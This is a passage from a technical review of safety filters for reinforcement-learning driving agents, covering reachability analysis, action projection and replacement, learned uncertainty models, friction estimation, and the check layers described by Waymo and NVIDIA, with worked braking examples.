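These conditions were also easier than those on a real street. The experiment excluded the pedestrians and cyclists in the recordings. The agent knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle, nothing blocked its view, and scenes that began in an unsafe state did not count.

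### Checks for continuous actions

Both experiments used a finite list of actions, so the software could test every one. If the actions are continuous, it can test the action that the policy proposes and look for an alternative only if that action fails the test.

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020), by Shao and colleagues, replaces an unsafe plan from the policy by sampling random plans near it and picking the closest safe one. If none of the samples is safe, the car executes a fallback action. Shao and colleagues tested the method on a drone and on motorway driving, but the driving task left out the hardest part of the problem, moving obstacles.

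Kochdumper and colleagues included moving traffic in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022). Their filter predicts the other vehicles' reachable sets and moves an unsafe plan to the nearest safe one. They trained an agent without the filter, then tested it with and without the filter in 2,000 traffic scenarios.

| | Collisions | Reached the goal |
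|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) |
| With the filter | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) |

The car reached its goal slightly more often with the filter. In one scene, the agent without the filter changed lanes too early and hit a lorry, while the agent with it waited a moment before changing lanes and reached its goal. Each check took 0.043 seconds.

This is the most encouraging result for continuous driving, but its guarantee is weaker than the table suggests. Wang and Althoff point out that in the driving task, the filter only ensures that the car avoids collisions until the end of the planning horizon. There is no inductive proof that another safe plan will always follow, so in principle the car could reach the end of a safe plan and have no safe action left. Zero collisions in 2,000 scenarios is also compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 700.

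Wang and Althoff designed their invariably safe sets to close this gap. They knew of no earlier method that gave a hard guarantee for continuous actions over unlimited time. They tested theirs on the same type of motorway recordings as the 2020 study, divided into 2,816 scenes of 40 seconds, and report that the guarantee did not impair the agent's performance, whereas the 2020 study found a drop of 8 to 22 percentage points. The difference may partly arise because a small correction to a continuous plan impairs performance less than losing one of only three manoeuvres.

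### Replacing the action altogether

A filter that always has a fallback ready doesn't need to find the safe action nearest to the agent's proposal. With action replacement, the filter discards an unsafe proposal and executes a verified action instead, however different it is. The replacement can be a random draw from the verified safe set or come from a fallback controller, such as the cruise control in the motorway study. A fallback controller has to supply only one safe action per state, so it is the only practical choice when computing the whole safe set would take too long.

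Replacement also avoids a side effect of projection. A projected action usually lies on the edge of the safe set, and Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves a much smaller safe set at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the safe set is very small. In the wall example, if the policy proposes coasting at 26 metres, projection brakes just hard enough to leave the car at exactly its stopping distance, where only full braking is safe. The induction guarantees that at least one safe action remains, but there may be no others for the policy to choose from.

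Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two control tasks: balancing a pendulum, and holding a drone steady as it moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They used TD3, SAC, a deep Q-network, and PPO with both continuous and discrete actions, and trained each configuration with ten random seeds. All three methods used the same control invariant set, which the team had computed beforehand, so the filter only had to check that every possible next state lay inside it.

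No filtered agent left the safe set, while unfiltered agents still did after training had converged. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required the fewest interventions. Projection did clearly worse when the agents received no signal about the interventions.

Penalizing the agent for each intervention improved both replacement and projection. Agents trained with this penalty earned the highest rewards, needed the fewest interventions, and on average outperformed unfiltered agents. A constant penalty was sufficient. Training on the executed action instead of the proposed one helped projection but harmed replacement, particularly with PPO, because the replacement is often an action the policy would rarely choose.

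Krasowski and colleagues think the results are likely to transfer to real systems, because engineers often reduce a complex system to a simple model plus a disturbance term. This argument is convincing for the absence of violations, which follows from the induction and not from the task. It is less convincing for the ranking of the methods. Both tasks consist of holding still in the middle of the safe set, so a penalty for going near the edge pushes the policy where it should go anyway, and a random safe action does little harm. A car in dense traffic has to go near its limits to make progress. Random safe actions on a motorway could include braking hard and then changing lanes a tenth of a second later, which would alarm the drivers behind.

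The benchmark also contains no other moving agents, and its mask for continuous actions could handle only box-shaped sets with the same centre as the full range. Stolz and colleagues have since developed better masks. The finding most likely to hold for cars is that a fallback controller combined with a penalty for triggering it was among the best methods and the simplest to implement.

### Caution and computing time

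Krasowski (2024) explains in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that verifying a driving policy once, before the car goes on sale, is unrealistic because the designer would have to determine every traffic situation that could occur, verify the policy in all of them, and start again after each update to the network. The alternative is to verify actions while driving, which requires calculations that finish before the next decision.

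The filter of Kochdumper and colleagues takes 0.043 seconds per check, which is fast enough for ten decisions a second. Masks take longer because they check every available action, not only the proposed one. In the motorway study of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, a training step took 5.46 seconds with the check and 0.112 seconds without it. The checked agents needed a third as many steps, but their training took 16 times as long. The Aachen agents took 0.17 seconds per step, partly because the software considered only two fallback manoeuvres, and trained for 500,000 steps in about a day.

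Such shortcuts make the safety check more conservative because each one must err on the side of rejecting safe actions, and the rejections add up. Krasowski warns that with a loose definition of safety, the software may be able to verify only trivial actions, such as standing still at an urban junction.

The assumed limits on other vehicles involve the same tradeoff as the braking rates in RSS. Limits that are too high make the reachable sets fill the road, so the agent has no room to drive. But a real vehicle can leave its predicted set if the limits are too low, and then the proof no longer applies.

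### Legal safety

The zeros in the motorway and junction tables refer only to collisions that the agent caused. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff excluded scenes in which another vehicle drove into the back of the agent's car, and Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff corrected their collision rates in the same way. This was reasonable because recorded vehicles cannot react and will drive straight through a car that is slower than the one it replaced. But the correction also removes crashes that the agent might provoke by being too cautious, for instance by braking hard where no human would. Neither study reports how many collisions it left out, and it is impossible to tell from replayed traffic which of them a real driver would have avoided.

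Both studies therefore guarantee only legal safety, which depends on other road users obeying traffic law. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if a neighbouring car can swerve across in 0.65 seconds, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway is never in a safe state, and the induction has no safe state to start from.

The designer still has to decide how much law-abiding behaviour to assume. Adding traffic rules to the prediction makes the car less conservative, partly by reducing the number of crashes that the safety guarantee covers. If the prediction for the Aachen junctions assumed that other drivers give way when they should, the agent could cross in front of a waiting car and would reach its goal more often. But if that driver pulled out anyway, the guarantee would not cover the crash. The present check would prevent it by making the agent wait.

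Dropping an assumption as soon as a driver violates it limits the damage, but only if the car still has time to respond. When the violation leaves no safe trajectory, Wang and Althoff suggest switching to an emergency planner that makes the collision less severe. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff had optimised the fallback planner in the Aachen study for comfort, which limited its ability to make the quick, uncomfortable manoeuvres that a car needs when another driver breaks the rules.

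## Acting safely when the dynamics are not fully known

The filters in the previous section guarantee safety only if the car and the traffic behave as their models allow. Designers know the laws of motion, but not how slippery a particular road is at a given moment or what the driver in the next lane intends. The agent could try to learn these things from experience, but it would have to crash to learn some of them.

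### Why experience alone is not enough

Without prior knowledge, an agent that explores at random must visit a dangerous state before it can label that state as dangerous, as García and Fernández point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012). A better learning algorithm cannot remove this problem. Suppose two roads have looked the same to the agent so far, but steering left next is harmless on one and fatal on the other. An agent with only its experience to go on cannot tell the two roads apart. It also can't avoid every untested action, because every action is untested at the start, and doing nothing in a moving car is an action too.

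*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, a method that learns a model of the dynamics from data and uses it to correct unsafe actions. In the first round of training SPICE has no data, so nothing corrects the policy's actions. The paper's definition of safe exploration exempts this first policy from any safety constraint. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a car that learned this way on a road would make its first journeys without this correction.

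García and Fernández start instead from a controller that is safe but mediocre. Their agent adds small random changes to the controller's actions, and returns to the original controller whenever it reaches a state unlike any in its memory. Without random changes, the agent never crashes but also never improves. Larger changes help it find better behaviour but make damage more likely. They tested the method on several tasks, including parking a car.

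Every guarantee of safe learning therefore depends on something the designer knew beforehand, and it fails if that knowledge is wrong.

### How much the unknowns change a speed limit

Designers are unsure about the car itself, including its grip, load, brake wear and delay in responding to commands. They are also unsure about sensor errors and other drivers' intentions. The earlier speed bound shows how much these uncertainties matter. With a leader 30 metres ahead at 20 m/s, a minimum gap of 5 metres and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars, the follower's highest safe speed was 26.5 m/s.

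If the follower reacts after a delay τ and the two cars brake at different rates, b_F for the follower and b_L for the leader, the bound is the speed v that solves

v τ + v² / (2b_F) = v_L² / (2b_L) + Δx − d

The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop, and the right side is the distance it has.

| Change to the example | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 26.5 m/s |
| The sensors overstate the gap by 1 m and the leader's speed by 0.5 m/s | 25.9 m/s |
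| The leader can brake at 8 m/s² | 24.5 m/s |
| Worn brakes or a heavy load limit the follower to 5 m/s² | 24.2 m/s |
| The follower starts braking after 0.5 s | 23.6 m/s |
| The road is wet and the follower is cornering | 19.6 m/s |
| The same wet bend, with the 0.5 s delay | 18.4 m/s |

The wet bend has the largest effect because low friction and cornering both reduce the braking available. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the tyres can produce only about 3.9 m/s² of total acceleration. If cornering takes 3 m/s², the friction circle leaves about 2.5 m/s² for braking. In this example the leader has already left the bend and can brake at the full 3.9 m/s². The bound is therefore lower than the leader's speed, so the follower has to let the gap grow.

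A filter that still used the dry-road values would allow 26.5 m/s in that bend. If the leader then made an emergency stop, the follower would hit it 3.4 seconds later at a relative speed of 11 m/s (40 km/h), even though every action had passed the filter.

The designer could always assume the worst case, with ice under the follower (a friction coefficient of 0.1) and a dry road under the leader. The speed bound would then be 10.7 m/s, about half the speed of the car ahead. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes this tradeoff in general terms. Very cautious limits on the model's error can leave a "small or even empty safe set", but the guarantee no longer applies if the limits fail to cover the system's real behaviour.

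### Limits fitted to recorded behaviour

A filter accounts for a disturbance bound by leaving a margin. Anderson and colleagues give an example of a car with a speed of 0.9 and a speed limit of 1, in arbitrary units. Each step changes the speed by a tenth of the acceleration, plus an unknown error of up to 0.01. Without the error, the car could accelerate at 1.0 for one step. With the error, it can safely accelerate at no more than 0.9. Over two steps, the errors can add up, so the two accelerations can total at most 0.8 instead of 1.0.

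The size of the error has to come from somewhere. Krasowski and colleagues call the kind of model that hard guarantees need "conformant", and it must cover both random variation and the designer's ignorance. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three degrees of conformance:

- Under reachset conformance, every measured value lies in the set that the model predicts for that moment.
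- Under trace conformance, the model can also reproduce each measured sequence from beginning to end.
- Under simulation conformance, it can reproduce the sequence of internal states as well as the measured outputs.

The weakest of these is enough for avoiding collisions, because if a conformant model rules out a position at a certain time, the real car cannot be there then. Rules about the order of events, such as stopping at a line before entering a junction, generally need trace conformance, because a model can contain every measured position and still permit sequences that no real car could drive.

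Lützow and colleagues keep the engineer's original model and add uncertainty to its starting state, inputs and equations. A linear program then finds the smallest uncertainty sets that account for all the recordings. Suppose a model predicts that a car braking fully from 20 m/s will slow to 14 m/s after one second, but three recordings show speeds of 13.9, 14.3 and 14.5 m/s. The smallest interval that covers them runs from 0.1 m/s below the prediction to 0.5 m/s above it. A filter must assume the weakest braking in this interval, 5.5 m/s², which lowers the speed bound from 26.5 to 25.3 m/s.

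Three stops are far too few. If a car makes n recorded stops and one more under the same conditions, the probability that the new stop is worse than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1). Keeping that probability to at most one in 1,000 requires 999 recorded stops. This bound holds for any distribution of braking rates, and Lützow and colleagues derive distribution-free bounds for whole models. In tests on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, their method covered new behaviour more reliably than the methods they compared it with, using sets of similar or smaller size.

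Fitting the limits to data turns a hard guarantee into a probabilistic one, because the next stop can always be worse than any in the data. Even the probabilistic guarantee holds only if the new stop happens under the same conditions as the recorded ones. A bound fitted to a thousand stops on dry summer roads is wrong when the car meets wet leaves, and a method that only fits bounds in advance cannot detect the error.

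Better computing would not solve this. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), which covers proving that steering networks behave safely, concludes that the model of disturbances, not the solver, limits the use of formal methods in automated driving.

### Models that become more certain with data

A fixed bound is equally wide for familiar and unfamiliar situations. A Gaussian process avoids this. It is a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is small near existing measurements and large far from them, so a filter can restrict the car less in states where it has data.

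Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use such a model to explore without losing control. They give the example of a self-driving car, for which random exploration would almost certainly end in a crash. The car should try something new only if it can afterwards return to a safe state, such as driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. The states from which the current policy always manages this form its region of attraction. Learning then repeats three steps:

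1. The program finds the state and action about which the model is least certain, among those where even a pessimistic prediction keeps the system inside the region.
2. The system tries that action, and the current policy brings it back.
3. The program updates the model with the result, improves the policy and computes a new region, which is usually larger.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy could balance the pendulum only within a small region. After 50 measurements the region was much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen.

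The proof assumes a policy that is already safe in some states, dynamics that change smoothly from state to state, and a statistical model whose stated uncertainty is accurate. The experiment did not fully meet the last condition, because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical confidence intervals too cautious and used two standard deviations instead. This gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states together. Their method also checks safety on a grid, so it becomes impractical with many variables, as does computing safe sets exactly.

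#### A filter for car-following

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined a Gaussian process with a barrier function. They split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown part d(s), which the Gaussian process estimates as

μ(s) − kσ(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ μ(s) + kσ(s)

where μ is the estimate, σ is its standard deviation and k sets the level of confidence. With k = 2, the interval has a confidence of about 95%. The filter applies the barrier condition to the worst value in the interval.

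In the earlier barrier example, a follower at 20 m/s was 40 metres behind a leader at 18 m/s and could keep its speed but not accelerate. Now suppose the road slopes downhill by an unknown amount. From a few measurements, the model estimates that the slope adds 0.3 m/s² to the car's acceleration, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The filter must allow for 0.7 m/s², two standard deviations above the estimate, so the car has to brake at that rate. When further data reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, braking at 0.4 m/s² is enough.

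Cheng and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated line of five cars on a straight road. The agent controlled the acceleration of the fourth car and earned reward for saving fuel. It received the position, speed and acceleration of every other car by radio. Its model of its own car left out a drag term, and its models of the drivers directly ahead and behind were inaccurate. The simulator also added random noise to every car's acceleration. The filter enforced a minimum distance of 2 metres between cars.

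With the filter, no run violated that distance at any point in training, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. The agents trained with DDPG never found a good policy, but with the filter they still had no violations.

The guarantee from Cheng and colleagues assumes that the designer has supplied a valid safe set. If the car reaches a state where no action satisfies the safety condition, the optimisation program allows a violation but penalises it so heavily that the program selects the smallest one possible. This "graceful degradation", as Cheng and colleagues call it, is sensible, but in traffic the smallest possible violation of a 2-metre distance can still be a collision. The 95% interval also applies to only one state at a time, while a car passes through thousands on a single journey.

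Udatha, Lyu and Dolan (2022) applied the same combination of ideas to merging in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging*. They used probabilistic barrier functions because ordinary ones need a good model of the car, which a designer may not have.

#### Larger models and a weaker promise

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Cheng and colleagues kept only the latest 1,000 or so. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) follows the same principle but can replace the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is. The agent explores where the networks disagree most, but it accepts a policy only if its cost stays within the limit under the most pessimistic plausible model.

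Ensuring safety without any prior knowledge is "unrealistic", according to As and colleagues, who assume an initial set of safe policies. Under this assumption, they prove that with high probability every policy used in learning stays within a budget for the expected cost of an episode. Because the budget limits only the expected cost, this is still a soft constraint, although it holds throughout training.

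On two simple balancing tasks with Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning, while a version that ignored its own uncertainty did. ActSafe's caution also lowered its final reward. On tasks with camera images, the neural networks start with random weights, so they offer no protection at first. Every agent therefore collected data for 200,000 steps before safety counted, which at ten decisions a second would be more than five and a half hours of driving. As and colleagues suggest that such data could come from a controlled or supervised setting, which for a car would mean a test track or a safety driver, as in the Twizy experiment.

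All of these methods extend what they have measured to similar states nearby, which is not always reliable on roads. A shaded bend with black ice can look almost the same to the sensors as the dry bend before it, and the model will then assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

### Checking the model while driving

The filter designed by Fisac and colleagues takes over from the learning agent at the edge of the safe set, as other filters do, but also whenever new measurements suggest that the model is becoming unreliable. After each measurement, the filter recalculates the probability that the true disturbance at the current state lies within the assumed bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over until the probability recovers.

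In tests of the method, real quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, learned to follow a changing target height. In the first experiment the learning controller began with all its settings at zero, so it let the aircraft fall. The filter stopped the fall above the floor. Within about a minute the aircraft was roughly following its target, which went as low as 10 centimetres above the ground, and it never crashed.

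The second experiment shows why the extra check is needed even when conditions stay the same. After ten seconds of flight, the program replaced its cautious initial bound with one fitted to the new data. Ten seconds of data was too little, so the new bound was too narrow. The aircraft soon measured disturbances near the edge of this new bound, and the filter kept it away from the ground until a better estimate was ready.

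In the third experiment, the team switched on a fan that the model did not include. With the check, the aircraft detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the airflow near the floor, but without it the aircraft hit the ground repeatedly.

A car would benefit less from such a check. The quadrotor could climb away from the fan into air that its model described well, but a car that detects a wet bend is already in it and has to brake with less grip. If the follower in the earlier example enters the bend at 26.5 m/s, it needs at least 2.7 seconds to slow to the correct bound of 19.6 m/s. Until then, its safety depends on the leader not braking hard. The check also reacts only to disturbances that the car can measure, and a car driving gently over a slippery road may measure nothing unusual.

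The version of the check used on the quadrotors gives only a local guarantee. Fisac and colleagues also describe a stronger check, which tests whether the model is right along the entire boundary that the safe controller must keep the robot from crossing, but they found it too slow for many robots. Their quadrotor model had just two variables, height and vertical speed.

### Measuring grip

Grip is one of the most important unknowns in a car. It is a small example of the exploration dilemma, because the car can find a tyre's limit only by approaching it. The force from a tyre depends on its slip, which is the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car, divided by the speed of the car. The table gives results from a standard tyre formula for a car driving straight ahead, with an illustrative tyre stiffness of 15 times the load.

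| Slip | Acceleration, friction 1.0 | Acceleration, friction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.72 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² |
| 5% | 5.7 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |

In gentle driving, a car's acceleration differs by 0.03 m/s² between a dry road and a wet one, and a 0.3% slope could cause the same difference. The effect of the wet road becomes obvious only when the car accelerates or brakes hard.

*Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this tyre formula to estimate grip during driving. A controller adjusts the estimate from measurements of slip and acceleration, and 50 times a second a planner uses the updated estimate to set its limits on tyre force. The system does not use reinforcement learning, but a safety filter around a learned policy could use the same estimate.

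Their system also checks whether the data fits the formula. Close to the grip limit, more slip produces hardly any more force, and beyond it the formula no longer applies. When the measured slope of force against slip becomes too flat, the software stops learning and gradually lowers its grip estimate towards the lowest value assumed possible. An abrupt change could leave the planner with no plan that meets all its constraints.

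In simulations with friction coefficients between 0.2 and 1.05, the car stayed within 0.05 m/s of its planned speed and needed 24.4% less time than one with a conservative controller, because a good estimate let it drive less cautiously. The method assumes that the true tyre parameters lie between known limits. If the road has less grip than the designer's lower limit, even the cautious estimate is too high. Zhou and colleagues have not yet reported a test on a real car.

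A car that estimates friction as it drives always gets the estimate too late for the first few metres of ice. Cars could avoid some of this delay by sharing measurements, so that a car slows down before it reaches a stretch where others have slipped. Researchers are working on both problems, as the titles of *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) and *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) indicate.

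### Several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses a list of candidate models instead of a single model with an error margin. Each model comes with a controller that a theorem prover has verified. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every model still on the list. After each step, the software removes any model whose predictions contradict what happened, so the agent has more actions to choose from as the list gets shorter.

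Suppose the list for the car-following example contains three models, in which both cars can brake at up to 6, 4 or 2 m/s². The speed bounds are then 26.5, 24.5 and 22.4 m/s, so the car starts with the lowest, 22.4 m/s. If it brakes and slows down at 3 m/s², the 2 m/s² model must be wrong, and the bound rises to 24.5 m/s. Fulton and Platzer also describe an agent that deliberately looks for tests that can rule out models and are safe under every remaining model. If a suitable test exists in every state, the agent eventually eliminates every wrong model.

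The first experiment used a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor, which changed between episodes, multiplied the effect of the acceleration command. The agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that relied on one model had 204.

The safety theorem requires that at least one model on the list is accurate. If none is, and the car never brakes hard enough to rule any of them out, it continues with a bound that is too high. If it instead brakes hard on ice and slows at only 1 m/s², that measurement rules out all three models at once and leaves the list empty. The published algorithm permits an action if it is safe under every remaining model, so with no models left it would permit every action while the car is on ice. A designer can easily prevent this by adding a rule that an empty list triggers the fallback manoeuvre, but the theorem doesn't guarantee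 that the manoeuvre is safe, since no valid model remains.

The method also requires at least one action that is safe under all remaining models. A longer list of candidate models is more likely to include the correct one, but it makes such an action harder to find.

### Drivers and pedestrians

A car can assume the worst about friction, brake wear and sensor errors and still move, though slowly, because these have physical limits that engineers can measure. If it also assumes the worst about people, it may be unable to move at all. Fulton and Platzer tested a car that approaches a pedestrian who may stay on the pavement or step onto a crossing. The car has a model for each possibility and must act safely under both until the pedestrian's movements rule one out.

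If the pedestrian could step out at any moment, the car must always be able to stop before the crossing. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it can drive at up to 19 m/s when it is 30 metres away, 11 m/s at 10 metres and 4.9 m/s at 2 metres. If the pedestrian walks on past the crossing, the car no longer has to allow for her stepping out and can continue. But if she stands at the kerb looking at a phone, her behaviour fits both models, so the car stops and waits as long as she stands there. Most human drivers would slow down, watch her for a moment and drive on.

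Gaussian processes have a different limitation when they are used to model people. Fisac and colleagues treat the unknown disturbance as a fixed function of the state, so the same state always produces the same disturbance. This assumption suits a fan or a slope. But two drivers with the same position and speed can have different intentions, and the sensors may not show which one is about to change lanes. More data about such states does not remove this uncertainty. In the car-following test of Cheng and colleagues, the other drivers could only speed up or slow down in a single lane, which removes most of this difficulty.

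Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods where a designer cannot enclose the possible errors in a set. That seems right for other drivers' intentions, because a set that covers everything a driver could physically do is too large to be useful, as the reachable sets in the previous section illustrate. The designer can therefore promise absolute safety against physical unknowns that stay within stated limits. For the behavior of other people, the designer can promise either a small probability of harm or legal safety.

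The probability that another driver will cut in is harder to estimate from recorded traffic than friction is, because drivers react to the car. Friction does not depend on the car's policy, but a driver who notices that automated cars always give way may start to cut in front of them. Recordings made before such cars were common would not contain this behaviour, so a bound fitted to those recordings could fail because the cars had become more cautious.

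## Constraints around learned planners in current vehicles

The networks that drive commercial robotaxis learn mainly from recorded driving, and engineers often refine them with reinforcement learning. The robotaxi operator Waymo and the chip maker NVIDIA describe separate software that checks the network's plan before the car follows it. This software is a safety filter for whole trajectories, but neither company publishes enough to show how strict its filter is.

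### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that the company uses to build its driver, its simulator and a critic that grades driving. The full-size versions are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. The driving network generates trajectories, and a separate validation layer in the car checks them.

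Waymo's design makes such a check easier. Its model produces a compact description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and the road layout, in addition to the long lists of numbers that neural networks normally pass between their parts. Software can use this description to measure the distance between a planned path and a cyclist, which it could not do if the cyclist were represented only by activity inside the network.

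Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer is itself based on AI. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo's "AI-based" layer may be hard in the sense that the planner cannot overrule it, but this does not mean that it catches every unsafe plan, and Waymo describes no proof that it does. Checking whether a path risks a collision requires predicting what other people will do, and a learned prediction can be wrong. Whether a bend demands too much grip, by contrast, can be checked with one line of arithmetic, v²/R.

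Waymo also calls the layer independent, but doesn't say how much the layer shares with the planner. Suppose the planner overlooks one hazard in 10,000 and the layer misses one in 100 of the resulting bad plans. If the two fail independently, one hazard in a million gets past both. If the planner overlooks hazards because they are missing from a list of objects that the layer also uses, the layer misses them too, and the figure stays at one in 10,000.

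In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Axios quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, as saying that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. An end-to-end system is a single network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies moving toward such systems, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo. Thirumalai's statement deserves some weight because Waymo has tried these systems, but outsiders cannot tell how far they fell short without numbers from those trials.

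### NVIDIA's rule-based guardrails

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models take camera video and text, and output a trajectory with a written explanation of the manoeuvre. The largest has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving video. According to NVIDIA, each trajectory has 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The model builds the trajectory from a sequence of accelerations and curvatures so that a vehicle can follow it.

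That property is weaker than safety. Such a path can require more grip than the tyres have, as a turn in the bicycle model can, and it can also lead the car into a lorry.

The published Alpamayo models run in data centres. Developers distil them into smaller networks for cars. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with these networks around the end of 2026 or early 2027, so the networks have no large fleet record yet.

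NVIDIA says that an end-to-end network does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel. The CLA's system is level 2, which means that a human driver must supervise it, so the safety stack is not the final safeguard.

NVIDIA offers a three-layer software platform called Halos OS for cars without a driver. The lowest layer is a certified operating system that, according to NVIDIA, isolates safety-critical functions from faults elsewhere. The middle layer provides standard interfaces, and the top layer contains the guardrails. NVIDIA's announcement, reposted by SelfDrivingCars360, describes these as deterministic, rule-based functions designed to stay within defined bounds. They include automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning.

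Deterministic rules are easier to analyse than a learned checker, because the same input always produces the same output. But several of the listed functions are meant to alert a driver, and a robotaxi has no driver. Emergency braking acts on the car itself, though it helps only if it begins while the car can still stop.

A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows an end-to-end model and a conventional modular system each receiving the sensor data. The car then follows either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. This is action replacement applied to trajectories, and the modular system apparently supplies the replacement. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on the driving model but does not explain how they work.

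| What the companies disclose about the check | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Type of check | separate AI-based layer | deterministic, rule-based functions |
| Standard applied | physical limits and traffic laws | defined bounds |
| Result of a rejection | not specified | fallback plan |
| Following distances and assumed braking rates | not specified | not specified |
| Assumptions about other drivers | not specified | not specified |
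| Frequency of interventions | not specified | not specified |

The missing rows matter most because two companies could both truthfully claim to enforce a hard following distance and still drive very differently. In the RSS example, changing one assumed braking rate shifted the safe distance by 11 metres.

### Learning in simulation, data from the road

Waymo and NVIDIA both use simulation for reinforcement learning. Waymo's driving software practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties for its actions. NVIDIA provides AlpaGym, a program for the same purpose in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

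Companies also use public roads to collect training data. Waymo uses a critic to search its driverless cars' logs for poor driving, then generates better alternatives as training examples. It tests the revised driver in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. NVIDIA and the ride-hailing company Bolt plan to start in Madrid in 2027, subject to regulatory approval, with cars that collect driving data but carry no riders (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). Bolt intends to deploy at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe.

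The Twizy updated its own network while driving on a private road, but neither company describes a car that does this in traffic. Safety on the road therefore depends on the checks in the car and on how well the simulator matches real traffic.

### Repairing a planner that already drives well

A company with a good planner may prefer to correct its dangerous behaviour without retraining the whole network. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, do this by dividing the car's possible states according to what the original policy π can handle:

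- The feasible set contains the states from which π stays safe for ever.
- The recoverable set contains states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions can bring the car safely back into it.
- From the remaining states, the car cannot get back to the feasible set safely.

A car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s can stop in 25 metres if it brakes at its limit of 8 m/s², but a policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 metres. At 60 metres from the wall, the policy can stop in time, so the state is feasible. At 40 metres, the policy would crash, but harder braking can still save the car, so the state is recoverable. At 24 metres, even full braking cannot prevent a crash.

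Guan and Li leave the original network untouched and add a correction with a gate:

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) δ(s)

Here δ is the learned correction and g is the gate, which is 1 in recoverable states and 0 in feasible ones. In the wall example, the gate opens 40 metres from the wall and the car brakes at 8 m/s². After about half a second, the car is 30 metres away and has slowed to 15.5 m/s, so braking at 4 m/s² is just enough to stop in time. The gate then closes, and the original policy completes the stop.

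The method finds the recoverable set by giving each state a score G. G is 1 in the feasible set, 0 in an unsafe state, and βⁿ if the fastest safe return takes n steps, where β is slightly less than 1. The method alternates between estimating G for the current correction and changing the correction to raise G. Guan and Li prove that this process finds every recoverable state and the fastest way back from each if the calculations are exact.

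The method is designed for a narrower goal than safety in general. In one of the paper's examples, a car on a slip road could stay safe under some policy but could not get back to where the original policy works. The method does not correct such a state, whereas a filter with its own fallback controller could protect the car there.

Braking is not always the right correction, as one recorded scene shows. The car was approaching a red light when a vehicle entered its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car slowed down, then braked harder, and the vehicles collided. Under the edited policy, which intervened three times for less than a second each, the car sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and passed with 53 centimetres to spare. Without either of the first two interventions, it crashed.

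The correction is impressive, but it is an uncomfortable example of safe driving. The method counts only collisions and departures from the drivable area as safety failures, so it does not prevent a correction that runs a red light. The other vehicle also followed its recorded path and could not react to a car accelerating past it.

### Why incidents remain despite the proof

Guan and Li tested the edited policy in 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that changed the entire network.

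| | Original policy | Edited policy | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired | – | 117 of 244 | 111 of 244 |
| Safe scenarios made unsafe | – | 13 of 1,464 | 593 of 1,464 |
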